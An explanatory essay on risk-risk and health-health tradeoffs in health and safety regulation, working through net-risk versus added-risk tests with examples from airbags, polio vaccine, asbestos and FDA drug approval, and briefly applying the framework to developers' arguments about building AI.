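# Risk-Risk and Health-Health Tradeoffs in Regulation, and What They Teach About Judging AI by Its Net Effect on Catastrophe

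## What a risk-risk tradeoff is

Aspirin relieves a headache, but it can upset the stomach, and in children it occasionally brings on Reye's syndrome, a dangerous illness of the liver and brain. Taking it means accepting a small chance of one harm to get rid of another, which economists and lawyers call a risk-risk tradeoff. Governments constantly make such tradeoffs when they regulate health, safety and the environment. In *Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management*, the law professor Wiener (1998) lists aspirin alongside public examples, such as hot water that cleans up an oil spill but damages marine life, and police chases that kill bystanders. He warns that some reported tradeoffs are probably exaggerated, and he thinks three decades of risk regulation had almost certainly done more good than harm.

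The side effects can still be large. Wiener's main evidence comes from hospitals, where harm caused by medical care is called "iatrogenic". Researchers at Harvard examined more than 30,000 hospital records from New York State and found that 3.7 per cent of stays led to an injury caused by the treatment, and that 14 per cent of those injuries were fatal. Scaled up to the whole United States, that came to over 150,000 deaths a year, more than from road and workplace accidents combined, though many of the dead were old and already very ill.

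Much of the field's vocabulary comes from Graham and Wiener's *Risk vs. Risk* (1995), a book of case studies. The *target risk* is the danger a measure is meant to reduce, here the headache. A *countervailing risk* is a danger the measure creates or increases, here the upset stomach. Some authors call this an "ancillary risk" instead. Side effects can also be good. Aspirin lowers the risk of a heart attack, and stricter limits on carbon monoxide in car exhaust, which regulators adopted to clean the air, also reduced deaths from accidental poisoning and suicide. Rascoff and Revesz's *The Biases of Risk Tradeoff Analysis* (2002) collected such cases and used the term *ancillary benefits* for reductions in dangers other than the target risk.

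All of these quantities are differences, so they need a *baseline*, the situation with which we compare the result. If the person with the headache would otherwise have taken nothing, the whole risk to the stomach counts against the aspirin. If they would have taken ibuprofen, which also irritates the stomach, only the difference in risk counts. Wiener likewise defines the countervailing risk to workers who strip asbestos out of buildings as the danger of that job minus the danger of the job they would otherwise have had.

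### Net risk and added risk

Someone deciding whether to approve a measure with side effects can apply either of two rules. Under a *net-risk test*, they judge the decision by the change in total risk, counting every risk it raises or lowers. Under an *added-risk test*, they count only the risks it raises.

The two can lead to opposite decisions. Suppose a microbe in a town's well water kills ten people a year. A disinfectant would kill the microbe, but its by-products cause cancer. The town also has an added-risk rule that no measure may cause more than one new death a year.

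| Option | Microbe deaths a year | Cancer deaths a year | Total | Net-risk test | Added-risk test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disinfectant (baseline) | 10 | 0 | 10 | | |
| Strong dose | 1 | 2 | 3 | passes | fails |
| Weak dose | 9.5 | 0.6 | 10.1 | fails | passes |

The rule forbids the strong dose, which saves seven lives a year on balance, and allows the weak dose, which does slightly more harm than good. Whether a dose reduces net risk also depends on the baseline. If the town would otherwise have piped in water that causes only two deaths a year, the strong dose, with three deaths a year, would be worse.

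An added-risk test is still attractive because it requires evidence only about the new danger, and because nobody can pass it with an optimistic estimate of lives saved elsewhere. One such test in US food law is the Delaney Clause, which forbids adding any carcinogen to food, however small the dose. Lave and Romer (1981) report in *A Survey of Safety Levels in Federal Regulation* that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) came to propose weighing risk against risk because the clause seemed to require actions that would cause more deaths than they prevented.

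The preservative sodium nitrite may cause cancer, but it also prevents botulism, a deadly form of food poisoning. According to Whipple (1985), in *Redistributing Risk*, when the FDA proposed to ban nitrite, the debate at first focused on the weak evidence about cancer and the unappetising grey colour of meat without nitrite, and barely mentioned the strong evidence about botulism. Whipple suspects that people had stopped fearing botulism because nitrite had been preventing it.

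Occasionally a tradeoff can be avoided because one option lowers both the target risk and the countervailing risk. Such an option is *risk-superior*, and in Graham and Wiener's diagrams it lies beyond the existing frontier of achievable protection. By 1997 passenger-side airbags in the United States had saved 164 people and killed 32 children. They passed a net-risk test, but the children's deaths still called for a remedy. Wiener (2020) recalls in *Learning to Manage the Multirisk World* that the remedy was to put children in the back seat and to design airbags that adjust to the person in front of them.

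### How the idea developed

Physicians have worried about cures that do harm since Hippocrates, but regulators have had a method for weighing risk against risk only since about 1980. That year Chauncey Starr and Chris Whipple, of the Electric Power Research Institute in California, published "Risks of Risk Decisions", which Kunreuther (1982) reprinted in *Risk*. They argued that society as a whole can reasonably weight a risk of death in proportion to its probability, much as it would a financial risk, but that this fails for the person exposed, who gives the risk a weight that grows without limit as death approaches certainty. When the analysts' judgement and the public's intuition diverge, the resulting conflict brings litigation, delay and anxiety. Every net-risk calculation relies on the societal view, since it adds up deaths across a population. The individual view helps to explain why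 the people at risk so often reject the result.

Whipple stated the net-risk idea explicitly five years later. He observed that a seat belt will occasionally trap someone in a burning car, but "the appropriate focus here is the net effect of a safety measure", and seat belts clearly do more good than harm.

Rascoff and Revesz credit the economist Lester Lave's book *The Strategy of Social Regulation* (1981) with the first explanation of the "risk-risk" concept. In the same year, Lave and Romer described eight frameworks for regulating health and safety, ranging from leaving them to the market to full benefit-cost analysis. Risk-risk was one of two that no federal agency was then using. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky had pointed out in "Richer Is Safer" (1980) that wealthier societies are healthier, and others concluded from this that the cost of a rule could itself cause deaths.

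*Risk vs. Risk* brought these strands together in 1995. Its cases ranged from hormone treatment after the menopause to lead recycling, and the countervailing risk did not always matter much. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's 1996 review of the book, contrasts two of them. Eating more fish exposes people to toxic contaminants, but the added cancer risk is minute beside the likely reduction in heart disease. Putting less chlorine in drinking water lowers a cancer risk, but the resulting increase in water-borne disease would probably far outweigh that benefit. Graham and Wiener blamed bad tradeoffs largely on narrow mandates, because an agency charged with reducing one danger has little reason to look at others, especially when the people who bear them have no say. Esty found this diagnosis convincing but thought the proposed cure, to "treat the whole patient", was too abstract to be of much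 use.

In *Health-Health Tradeoffs*, Sunstein (1996) turned the argument into legal proposals. He wanted Congress to require agencies to minimise net risk, and courts to treat a decision that raises total risk as arbitrary. But people care about more than the expected number of deaths. They also mind whether a risk is involuntary, unfairly distributed or potentially catastrophic, and Sunstein thought that considered judgements of this kind deserve weight. In 2001 Graham, a practitioner of the method, became head of the White House office that reviews federal regulations. A year later, Rascoff and Revesz charged that the method's users counted the bad side effects of rules and overlooked the good ones.

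### Who bears the new risk, and how it arises

Graham and Wiener sort tradeoffs by whether the countervailing risk is the same type as the target risk and whether it falls on the same people. This gives four categories, shown here with examples from Whipple and Wiener.

| | Same type of risk | Different type of risk |
|---|---|---|
| **Same population** | *Risk offset*: after a ban on the sweetener cyclamate, consumers turn to saccharin, another suspected carcinogen | *Risk substitution*: a flame retardant protects children from burns and exposes them to a possible carcinogen |
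| **Different population** | *Risk transfer*: controls on nuclear plants' emissions reduce the public's radiation dose and increase the workers' | *Risk transformation*: the clean-up of a toxic waste site lowers residents' cancer risk and exposes workers to fatal accidents |

The sweeteners are the simplest case, because both risks are cancer. Even so, the United States banned cyclamate and kept saccharin, while Canada did the reverse. Whipple notes that saccharin looked more dangerous than cyclamate in high-dose animal tests, and he suspects that American officials went wrong by considering the two several years apart. The flame retardant, TRIS, was added to children's pyjamas in the early 1970s under a hurried federal safety rule. About five years later, people became concerned that absorbing it through the skin could cause cancer. To compare the dangers of burns and cancer, one has to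 decide how many burns are as bad as one case of cancer.

When a regulation shifts risk from one group to another, the total risk doesn't show who bears it, which many people care about. Whipple cites a 1981 French study of nine systems for controlling the liquid and gas that nuclear plants release. In eight of them, the workers who installed or monitored the equipment received more additional radiation than the public avoided, in two cases 400 times as much. On dose alone, those eight fail a net-risk test. But Whipple declined to call them wrong, because workers and the public differ in what they know about the danger, whether they have consented to it and whether they are paid for it.

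The type of risk also affects who notices it. In Sunstein's example, nuclear safety rules make nuclear power more expensive, which leads to more coal burning and therefore more acid rain. Different federal agencies regulate reactors and acid rain, and neither has authority over both.

Rascoff and Revesz sort the same material by how many causal steps separate the rule from the new harm. In a *direct* tradeoff, the measure itself does the damage, as when removing asbestos stirs up undisturbed fibres. *Substitution effects* add a step, because people must first switch to another product or process. *Lulling effects* occur when people feel protected and take less care; parents who trust a child-resistant cap, for example, may leave the bottle within reach. The most steps are involved when a rule makes people poorer and poverty damages their health. The causal link is usually firm in direct tradeoffs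 and more tenuous in the rest, so this scheme is a better guide than Graham and Wiener's table to how much evidence a claimed side effect needs, though their table is better for seeing who gains and who loses.

The word "substitution" means different things in the two schemes. Rascoff and Revesz call the switch from cyclamate to saccharin a substitution effect, but it belongs in the "offset" box of Graham and Wiener's table. TRIS is a "risk substitution" in that table, but Rascoff and Revesz class it as a direct effect because the treated pyjamas themselves carried the hazard.

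### The two meanings of "health-health"

The term "health-health" is even more confusing because it has two meanings. Sunstein uses it for any case in which reducing one health risk increases another, which makes it a synonym for risk-risk. The economists Randall Lutter and John Morrall use "health-health analysis" only for deaths attributable to the money a rule costs.

Wiener compares countervailing risks to the side effects of a drug, which would occur even if medicine were free and every patient could have it. He compares deaths from cost to triage, where treating one patient leaves less for the next. A rule that costs nothing can therefore still have countervailing risks. Home insulation, for example, may pay for itself but also trap polluted air indoors. It is also possible for a very expensive rule to have no side effects beyond its expense. Wiener feared that if analysts used "health-health"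 for both ideas, they would calculate the deaths from cost and keep neglecting the side effects.

Rascoff and Revesz prefer to classify deaths from the cost of regulation as a kind of risk tradeoff. Graham and Wiener had argued that such deaths are not specific to safety rules, since any government spending could cause them. Rascoff and Revesz answer that direct side effects are not specific to safety rules either, since roads and dams also have them. Their classification seems right, but deaths from cost and deaths from direct side effects still need separate names because they call for different evidence. Using "health-health analysis" only for deaths attributed to cost keeps the two distinct.

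### Cost-benefit analysis and precaution

Risk-risk analysis is narrower than cost-benefit analysis. It compares only risks, leaving out price, convenience and pleasure, so it requires less data and nobody has to put a price on a life. But ignoring everything except risk can lead to absurd results. Lave and Romer point out that people who considered only health would cook their food to mush to kill every germ.

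The precautionary principle, in its common form, holds that a serious threat can justify preventive action before the science is settled. Risk-risk analysis is compatible with this, but the analyst must also ask what harm the precaution itself might cause. Wiener thinks the case for precaution is strongest when a danger could end civilisation, since nobody would be left to learn from the mistake. Even then, he argues, precautions can create "catastrophe–catastrophe trade-offs" that someone has to assess.

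Decisions about artificial intelligence can take this form. A company might concede that a powerful system it plans to build adds some risk of disaster, but argue that building it lowers the total risk because a less careful developer would otherwise build one first. That argument is irrelevant under a test that counts only added risk, but it could succeed under a test of net risk. The result would then depend heavily on the baseline, which is a guess about what other developers would do if the company held back.

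## How a net-risk test is calculated and what it assumes

To apply a net-risk test, an analyst lists the risks that a decision would raise or lower, chooses a baseline, and estimates how far each risk would move from it. The analyst then converts the changes into a common unit, usually deaths or years of life, adds them up, and does the same for every alternative. In symbols, the result for one option is:

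net reduction in risk = w₁(B₁ − A₁) + w₂(B₂ − A₂) + …

B₁ is the expected number of harms of one kind under the baseline, A₁ is the expected number if the measure goes ahead, and w₁ is the weight given to each such harm. The other terms do the same for other kinds of harm. The target risk adds a positive term, and each countervailing risk adds a negative one. An option passes if the total is above zero, and the best option has the largest total.

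### Airbags

Early American airbags are a good first case because their benefit and harm can both be counted in car crash deaths. An airbag has to inflate in a few hundredths of a second, and a bag forceful enough to stop an unbelted adult can kill a child sitting close to it. The baseline is the same crashes in the same cars without airbags, with seat belt use unchanged.

According to federal figures from early 1997 cited by Wiener, driver-side airbags had saved 1,500 people and killed 19, a net gain of 1,481 lives. The passenger-side figures given earlier, 164 saved and 32 killed, give a net gain of 132. Adding these together and reporting 1,613 lives saved would be misleading, because driver-side airbags saved about 79 people for each one they killed, while passenger-side airbags saved only about five. A regulator can require one without the other, so each needs its own calculation.

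The number killed is also much more certain than the number saved. Investigators can usually tell when a bag has killed a child, but nobody can identify the people who would have died without one, so statisticians have to estimate the number saved by comparing crashes with and without airbags. The uncertainty doesn't threaten the result here, because the passenger-side bag would fail the net-risk test only if the estimate of 164 lives saved were more than five times too high.

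The passenger-side bag looks worse when we count years of life instead of lives. If each child who died lost 70 years and each person saved gained 40, the bags gained 6,560 years and lost 2,240. The ratio of good to harm drops from about five to one to about three to one, which still passes the test. The bags clearly failed for children alone. John Graham and colleagues estimated in 1997 that a passenger-side bag raised a front-seat child's risk of death by 21 to 88 per cent.

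### The risk protection frontier

An airbag that is better than no airbag may still be a bad design. Carmakers could "depower" the bag so it inflates less forcefully, or develop a "smart" bag that adjusts to the crash speed and the person in the seat. The table compares the three designs on the passenger side. The figures for the original bag are real ones from 1997, with the same assumptions about years of life. The figures for the other two designs are invented.

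| Option | People saved | Children killed | Net lives | Net years of life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No airbag (baseline) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Original airbag | 164 | 32 | 132 | 4,320 |
| Depowered airbag | 140 | 12 | 128 | 4,760 |
| Smart airbag | 170 | 5 | 165 | 6,450 |

Depowering spares 20 children but fails to save 24 people whom the stronger bag would have saved. It is slightly worse measured in lives and better measured in years of life, so the choice between those two designs depends on which measure is used. The smart bag does better than both on either measure.

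Graham and Wiener illustrate this with a *risk protection frontier*, adapted from the curve economists use to show the combinations of two goods that an economy can produce. The vertical axis shows protection of adults in crashes, and the horizontal axis shows protection of children from the airbag. With a given technology, a gentler airbag protects more children and fewer adults, so the original and depowered designs are two points on the same downward-sloping curve. A smart airbag is risk-superior and lies on a new curve further out.

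Surgery went through the same kind of shift in the nineteenth century. Wiener recounts that in one hospital Joseph Lister studied, deaths from infection after amputation fell from 45 to 15 per cent once surgeons used antiseptics. Before that, surgeons could reduce the number of infected wounds only by operating less, which left more gangrene untreated. Antiseptics had tradeoffs too, because they damaged the patient's tissue, and Lister spent two decades looking for gentler ones.

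People can easily mistake a poor choice for a point on the frontier, where reducing one risk means increasing another. Much of the supposed conflict in the 1990s between protecting adults and protecting children with airbags was avoidable with what people already knew. Children are safer in the back seat even in cars without airbags, so the eventual remedy, moving them there, was available from the start. France and Germany already required it. General Motors had even sold some cars in the 1970s with airbags that inflated more gently in slow crashes.

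The choice among the airbags in the table also depends on the decision rule. "First, do no harm", taken literally, rejects all three. The political scientist Charles Lindblom advised agencies in 1959 to neglect many side effects and trust other agencies to watch for them. A regulator who followed that advice would prefer the original bag to the depowered one, however many children the original killed. A rule that a measure must do more good than harm allows all three designs but does not help choose among them. Wiener's own rule is to pick the option with the largest reduction in target risk after subtracting the increase in countervailing risk and any cost. Under this rule, a side effect can matter even when the benefits far outweigh it, because it can make another option the better choice.

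### When to stop looking for side effects

Any measure has endless possible consequences, and studying them takes money and time, during which the target risk continues. Wiener proposes that regulators minimise the total expense and harm from analysis, including delay, and from the errors they make by analysing too little. In practice, they should keep investigating as long as the next piece of research is likely to prevent more harm than the delay causes. Sunstein reaches much the same rule and stresses that research is worth waiting for only if it could change the decision.

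Suppose a measure would save 100 lives a year for ten years, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it has a hidden side effect that would kill 150 people a year. If officials approve it immediately, it saves a net 85 lives a year on average, or 850 over the decade. If they first wait six months for a study that settles the question, and approve the measure only if it is safe, it saves 855 on average, so waiting is slightly better. If the study takes a year, the average falls to 810, and immediate approval is better.

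Officials might do better still by approving the measure, running the six-month study at the same time, and withdrawing the measure if the results are bad. That saves about 898 lives on average. In his 2020 essay, Wiener recommends building this kind of learning into regulation where conditions are changing or where experience will soon resolve an uncertainty. The drawbacks are that somebody has to collect the data and businesses find it hard to plan around rules that keep changing. The approach also depends on officials noticing the harm in time and being able to stop it.

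The weakness of the stopping rule is that analysts must guess the size of a side effect to decide whether it is worth studying. Wiener points out that remote effects are not always smaller than immediate ones, so the analysis has no natural stopping point. And if thinking takes effort, analysts must also think about how much to think, and so on without end. He concedes that this problem has no exact mathematical solution. He suggests working in stages, starting with a quick estimate and checking over the years how well such estimates predict the results of full studies.

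Some side effects also can't be studied in advance. When the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved to ban asbestos, it could have tested right away whether other brake linings were less safe. But some products had no substitute for asbestos, and the agency expected the ban to lead industry to invent one. Sunstein thinks it may be reasonable in such a case to regulate first and assess the new material once it exists.

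### The argument behind the test

The case for deciding by net risk can be set out as five premises:

1. What matters in choosing between options is the total harm that would occur under each.
2. The harms can be measured in a common unit.
3. Harms to different people can go into the same sum.
4. Analysts can estimate the effects well enough for the sum to be informative.
5. The person or body making the decision is entitled to act on the result.

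If all of these assumptions are true, the option with the least total harm is the right one. Arithmetic can't establish any of them, and people who reject a net-risk calculation often dispute one of the assumptions rather than the numbers.

### Total harm and common units

Sunstein treats total harm as the right measure only as a "first approximation". He also considers threats to future generations and the dread of particular kinds of death, along with the concerns about consent, fairness and catastrophe already mentioned. He thinks it fully rational to weigh these concerns, even if that means tolerating more deaths from a familiar, voluntary risk than from one forced on people. He excludes judgements that rest on confusion, such as a refusal to admit that any tradeoff exists.

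These concerns affect the calculation in different ways. Dread is about how bad a particular death is, so a weight can represent it. Wiener cites survey research in which people treated death from cancer as about twice as bad as death from a sudden injury. Suppose a measure prevents 10 cancer deaths and causes 15 fatal accidents. On a simple count, it fails because it causes five more deaths than it prevents. If each cancer death counts double, it prevents the equivalent of 20 accidental deaths and causes 15, so it passes.

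The potential for catastrophe is harder to represent. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing a thousand people and the certain death of one person both equal one expected death. But a single accident that kills a thousand people may also destroy a town, along with the families and institutions that would have helped the survivors, and a count of deaths leaves that out. Consent and fairness depend on who bears a risk and how they came to bear it, so weighting deaths by type cannot capture them.

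Even when every harm is a death, people can disagree about what unit to count, as the depowered airbag showed. Sunstein suggests that a rule may well be worthwhile if it saves 13 children and endangers 15 elderly people. He favours counting quality-adjusted life-years, in which a year of poor health counts as less than a year of good health. This measure accounts for how long and how well people would live, but it gives less weight to saving an old or disabled person, which many people find unjust.

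Economists try to derive weights from what people pay for safer products or say in surveys that they would pay. Sunstein distrusts both methods. We can learn little about how someone would value safety at work from which car they buy, and in surveys people often offer about the same amount whether a programme would save a few animals of a species or a great many. If the analyst can't defend a particular weight, it is more honest to report the weight at which the answer changes. In the cancer example, the measure passes if a cancer death is more than one and a half times as bad as an accidental one, and readers can judge whether it is.

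### Putting one person at risk to protect another

According to later figures that Wiener reports, passenger-side airbags had killed 52 people by late 1997, 49 of them children, including 12 babies in rear-facing seats. Wiener calls the children "involuntary innocents" who had no political voice. Many of the adults the airbags saved could have protected themselves by wearing a seat belt. In the net-risk calculation, saving one of these adults offsets the death of one of these babies.

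The rights-based objection to a net-risk test is that each person has a claim not to be harmed, and a benefit to somebody else doesn't remove that claim. On this view, failing to prevent a death in a crash is different from requiring a device that kills someone who would have lived. Philosophers often illustrate the point with a surgeon who could save five patients by killing a healthy person for organs. The killing would reduce the number of deaths, but almost everyone thinks it would be wrong.

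Defenders of the net-risk test answer that an absolute ban on causing harm would rule out nearly every safety measure, since nearly all have some side effect. Wiener cites the legal scholar Christopher Schroeder, who argued in 1986 that justice allows people to impose some risk on others, and the psychologist Jonathan Baron, who argued in 1995 that insisting on no side effects can increase the total harm. This is a good argument against an absolute ban, but it doesn't show that simply adding up the deaths is right, because someone can reject both.

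The surgeon's victim is a particular person who is certain to die and gains nothing. Most safety rules instead spread small chances of harm over many people, so the objection from rights depends on whether those people also benefit. During an epidemic, a vaccine that occasionally causes the disease can still improve every child's chance of staying healthy, so each child's parents have a reason to agree to it. The objection is much weaker when the people who bear the new risk are also the people protected.

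Airbags fall somewhere in between. An airbag endangers a small child in the front seat without protecting them, but most children grow up to be adults whom airbags protect, so a child may still gain over a whole lifetime. In an example Esty discusses, a well-organised community blocks a waste incinerator, which ends up in a place with less political influence. The residents there can't expect a similar gain later. Such transfers are sometimes deliberate. Sunstein expects interest groups to lobby for rules that move risks onto other people, including their competitors.

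Consent and pay can also matter, as Whipple noted of nuclear workers and Wiener notes of people who clean up toxic waste. A net-risk calculation should therefore show the result for each affected group as well as the total. If some people would face a higher risk without agreeing to it or getting anything in return, a positive total is not enough to justify the decision. Wiener suggests that governments may owe such people special concern.

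### Evidence and the dispute over precaution

The airbag figures above became available only after years of use, and regulators often have to decide with much less evidence. In *Risk-risk tradeoffs*, Lofstedt and Schlag (2016) describe how officials in England, after the outbreak of mad cow disease, feared that reusable instruments for removing tonsils might spread the human form of the disease between patients. They required surgeons to use disposable instruments instead. Several hundred patients bled excessively and one died, while nobody had shown that the reusable instruments had infected anyone. The officials reversed the decision in less than a year.

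Wiener argues that exaggerating the target risk can justify a measure that does more harm than good, even though officials in that position may feel that assuming the worst is cautious. He quotes the policy scholar Howard Margolis on a common double standard, in which regulators accept the flimsiest evidence for the target risk but demand hard proof of any side effect. The opposite bias is just as possible, and would make it look safer to leave harmful products alone.

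Critics, especially in Europe, have argued that the side effects are often exaggerated. In *The precautionary principle and risk-risk tradeoffs*, Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2008) reviewed many cases that other writers had described as tradeoffs and judged that only a few were real ones. Often a safer alternative had been available at the time, and in some cases the supposed side effect never occurred. They concluded that worries about tradeoffs are not a good reason to reject the precautionary principle, but that sound decisions should always consider reasonable tradeoffs and try to reduce them.

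Lofstedt and Schlag report that Hansen and colleagues thought there was too little evidence that banning asbestos brake linings would cause more road deaths. Hansen and colleagues also called the danger to workers who clean up waste sites "hypothetical", because nobody had statistics on deaths or injuries in that work.

Graham and Wiener (2008) replied in a comment. They objected to how Hansen and colleagues had chosen and classified the cases, and said their critics' account of brake linings ignored a longer discussion in *Risk vs. Risk* and a 1991 court decision on the asbestos ban. They also thought it absurd to call a tradeoff false because a better option exists, since climate change is still a real risk even when clean energy is available. Better options may also have side effects. Hansen and colleagues recommended ethanol in place of MTBE, a petrol additive, without considering that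 farmers might clear forests to grow the corn for it. They also suggested removing mosquito breeding sites, which would mean draining wetlands.

Graham and Wiener are right that a side effect is real even when a safer alternative exists. But as Hansen and colleagues point out, the side effect is then a reason to choose that alternative, and it doesn't justify leaving the target risk alone. A proper net-risk test would reach the same conclusion, because it compares all the options.

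A lack of statistics is a poor reason to treat the accident risk at the waste sites as hypothetical. The work involves digging, lorries and heavy machinery, and accident rates for similar jobs are well known. An estimate based on those rates may be wrong, but it is likely to be closer to the truth than zero. The risk from changing brake linings is more doubtful, because only tests could show whether a different lining stops a car as well.

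*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a later chapter by Hansen and Tickner for the European Environment Agency, examined 88 cases in which critics said that regulators had acted against a danger that didn't exist. Hansen and Tickner accepted only four as false alarms. One was the 1976 American campaign against swine flu. The campaign led to some deaths, and because the target risk turned out to be unfounded, no benefit offset them.

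Hansen and Tickner counted four of the 88 cases as false alarms, which suggests that regulators are wrong about whether a danger exists much less often than their critics claim. The number is low partly because their definition required high confidence that the danger was not real, and about a third of the cases were still unresolved. The count also doesn't show whether the measures reduced net risk, since a measure against a real danger can still do more harm than good. Some of the 88 were classed as risk-risk tradeoffs, which didn't count as false alarms.

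### Who is entitled to decide

Regulators cannot get consent from each person affected, as a doctor can from a patient before weighing a drug's side effects, so they rely on the law, which does not always permit them to compare risks. Sunstein contrasts the main American pesticide statute, which requires the EPA to consider all the costs and benefits of using a pesticide, with the rules on toxic substances at work, which probably forbid officials to weigh dangers elsewhere. In 1996 Congress explicitly allowed the EPA to compare risks in drinking water. If removing as much as possible of one contaminant would increase other dangers, the agency may choose the level that minimises the overall risk.

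A narrow mandate can make sense when the agency knows little about the side effect or when another agency is responsible for it. But Sunstein sees no sign that other agencies systematically deal with the risks that regulation creates. He proposes that courts let an agency minimise net risk unless Congress has clearly said otherwise.

Even when an agency has legal authority, the people calculating net risk may want a particular answer. A senior Swedish civil servant told Lofstedt that he found the idea of risk-risk tradeoffs logical, but that if his minister wanted to phase out a chemical, he would do everything he could to get the bill passed, "whether it is completely sensible or not". A British official interviewed for the same article said his department followed the subject with keen interest and took pride in using evidence.

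Environmentalists also worry that technical analysis favours whoever can afford the most scientists and lawyers. Esty replies that an open analysis with clear rules is harder to manipulate than a decision made with no analysis. That is probably true where outsiders can see the assumptions and challenge them. The argument is much less reassuring when the organisation that wants to go ahead also chooses the baseline, estimates the benefits and keeps its calculations private.

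### How the balance changed for polio vaccine

A measure can pass a net-risk test for decades and then fail it without becoming any more dangerous, as the oral polio vaccine did in the United States. The oral vaccine contains a live, weakened virus. It is cheap, easy to give, and better than the injected vaccine at preventing people from passing the infection on. Very rarely, though, the weakened virus recovers its strength and paralyses the vaccinated child or someone in close contact with them. The injected vaccine can't cause this because it contains a killed virus.

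In 1952 polio paralysed more than 21,000 Americans. The injected vaccine, introduced in 1955, sharply reduced that number, and the oral vaccine largely replaced the injected one during the 1960s. Naturally occurring polio last spread within the country in 1979. Over the next two decades the oral vaccine paralysed about eight people a year, causing nearly all the remaining cases.

The oral vaccine had a lower net risk than the injected vaccine only if, by being better at stopping the virus from spreading, it prevented more than eight cases of paralysis a year that the injected vaccine would not have prevented. That was plausible while polio was common. After 1979, almost all of the extra benefit came from protection against outbreaks started by travellers. If such an outbreak would have paralysed 100 people and only the oral vaccine could have prevented it, the chance of an outbreak had to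 be above 8 per cent a year for the oral vaccine to be the better choice.

That chance shrank as other countries eliminated the disease, and the last case of naturally occurring polio in the Americas was in 1991. From 1997, official American advice was to give children two injected doses, then two oral ones, which reduced the danger while keeping some of the oral vaccine's advantages. Since 2000, the routine schedule has used only the injected vaccine.

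Natural polio was absent because people were vaccinated, so it would have been a serious mistake to compare the eight cases a year with that absence and conclude that children no longer needed any vaccine. Wiener comes close to this mistake when he explains why smallpox vaccination in England, compulsory from 1853, became voluntary in 1948. He says the vaccine was by then causing more cases than the nearly extinct virus. But the few remaining natural cases occurred with vaccination in force. Judging the change requires knowing how many there would have been without compulsion, which depended on how often travellers brought the virus in and how quickly doctors could contain it.

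## Drug approval: harm from unsafe drugs against harm from delay

A regulator judging a new drug has only a few trials to go on, whereas American officials had decades of experience with the oral polio vaccine by the time they gave it up. The regulator can approve a drug that doesn't work or does more harm than good (a Type I error in statistics), or refuse one that would have helped (a Type II error). Delay is a temporary refusal, so if a drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each extra year of review leads to 5,000 deaths that the drug would have prevented.

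In drug approval, the target risk is harm from bad drugs, and the countervailing risk is illness that good drugs would have treated. Sunstein calls the benefits that patients lose through careful screening "opportunity benefits". An agency can approve a bad drug (a Type I error) or reject a good one (a Type II error). It could eliminate the first error by rejecting every drug, or the second by approving every drug. Larger trials reduce both errors, but they take longer and so delay approval.

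### Thalidomide and the drug lag

A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The drug caused severe malformations, most recognisably missing or shortened limbs, in around 10,000 babies. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey kept asking the manufacturer for better safety data, and the drug never went on general sale. It still harmed a small number of American babies, because the manufacturer had given samples to doctors.

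Congress responded with the Kefauver-Harris amendments of 1962. Until then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe, and could sell it if the FDA didn't object in time. Afterwards it needed the agency's approval and had to prove in well-controlled studies that the drug worked. Thalidomide was an odd reason to require proof that drugs work, because its problem was safety. The older law already covered that, and Kelsey had used it to hold the drug back.

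In 1973, the economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure the cost of the amendments. From the pattern before 1962, he predicted that companies would have introduced about 41 new drugs a year without them, compared with the roughly 16 they actually introduced. He also found little sign that the amendments had mainly kept out useless drugs, since doctors had generally stopped prescribing those anyway. He put the net loss to patients at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 per cent tax on drug sales.

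Peltzman's result depends on his assumption that the earlier pattern would have continued. Later economists found that drug research had also become less productive in Britain, which had no such law, though the decline there was less steep. So the amendments probably explain only part of the drop.

Critics called the resulting gap between countries the "drug lag". British doctors had several beta-blockers, a class of heart drug, years before American doctors did. Trials later showed that these drugs prevent deaths after a heart attack, so some Americans probably died because of the lag. But the lag also protected Americans from practolol, a British beta-blocker that damaged patients' eyes and blinded some of them. Its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975.

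### Which victims people can see

President Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal, but it is hard to think of a reviewer who became famous for approving a good drug quickly. *A Deadly Caution* (2015), published by the Foundation for Economic Education, a free-market think tank, is a well-known version of this complaint. Newspapers can name some of the people killed by a bad drug and blame the FDA for approving it, but when the agency holds back a good drug, the people who die are in an "invisible graveyard", because nobody can tell which of them it would have saved. An official who wants to avoid blame will therefore approve drugs too slowly.

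The economists Kip Viscusi and Ted Gayer also think that the FDA gives losses more weight than gains, according to *Behavioral Public Choice*, the Mercatus Center's summary of their work. This account of the agency's incentives is plausible, but it leaves out the pressure for approval from drug companies and patients. It also assumes that the victims of bad drugs are easy to identify, which is true only if the harm is distinctive. Doctors noticed thalidomide because the malformations it caused were otherwise very rare. The painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, raised the risk of heart attacks, which are common, so hardly any of the patients it harmed could know that the drug was responsible. The FDA scientist David Graham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

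Victims of delay can sometimes identify themselves, too. People with AIDS in the 1980s knew they had a fatal disease and knew which experimental drugs might help. In October 1988 more than a thousand protesters surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access. The agency loosened its rules on drugs for life-threatening diseases that month, and in 1992 it created a quicker route to market called accelerated approval.

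### Choosing a threshold by the harm of each error

Whether the FDA is too cautious depends on how bad each error would be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used Bayesian decision analysis to quantify both errors. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019) published a revised version under the same title.

In the modelled trials, half the patients receive the new drug and half receive a placebo or the existing treatment. Statisticians then divide the difference between the two groups by the amount of variation they would expect from chance. The usual practice is to require a result above 1.96, which a drug that does nothing has only a 2.5 per cent chance of producing. The trial also has to be large enough to give an effective drug a good chance of passing, typically 80 or 90 per cent. These conventions are the same however serious the disease is.

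In their Bayesian analysis, Montazerhodjat and Lo instead look for the threshold and trial size that minimise expected harm. They start with a *prior*, the probability before the trial that the drug works, and set it at 50 per cent. They rate the harm from each error on a scale from 0 for no loss of health to 1 for death.

Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects without helping them. Montazerhodjat and Lo set this harm, c₁, at 0.07 per patient, based on American data about harm from medical treatment. Refusing an effective drug leaves patients with the disease, so they set that harm, c₂, equal to the disease's severity, which they calculate from deaths and disability among people who have it. The severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer.

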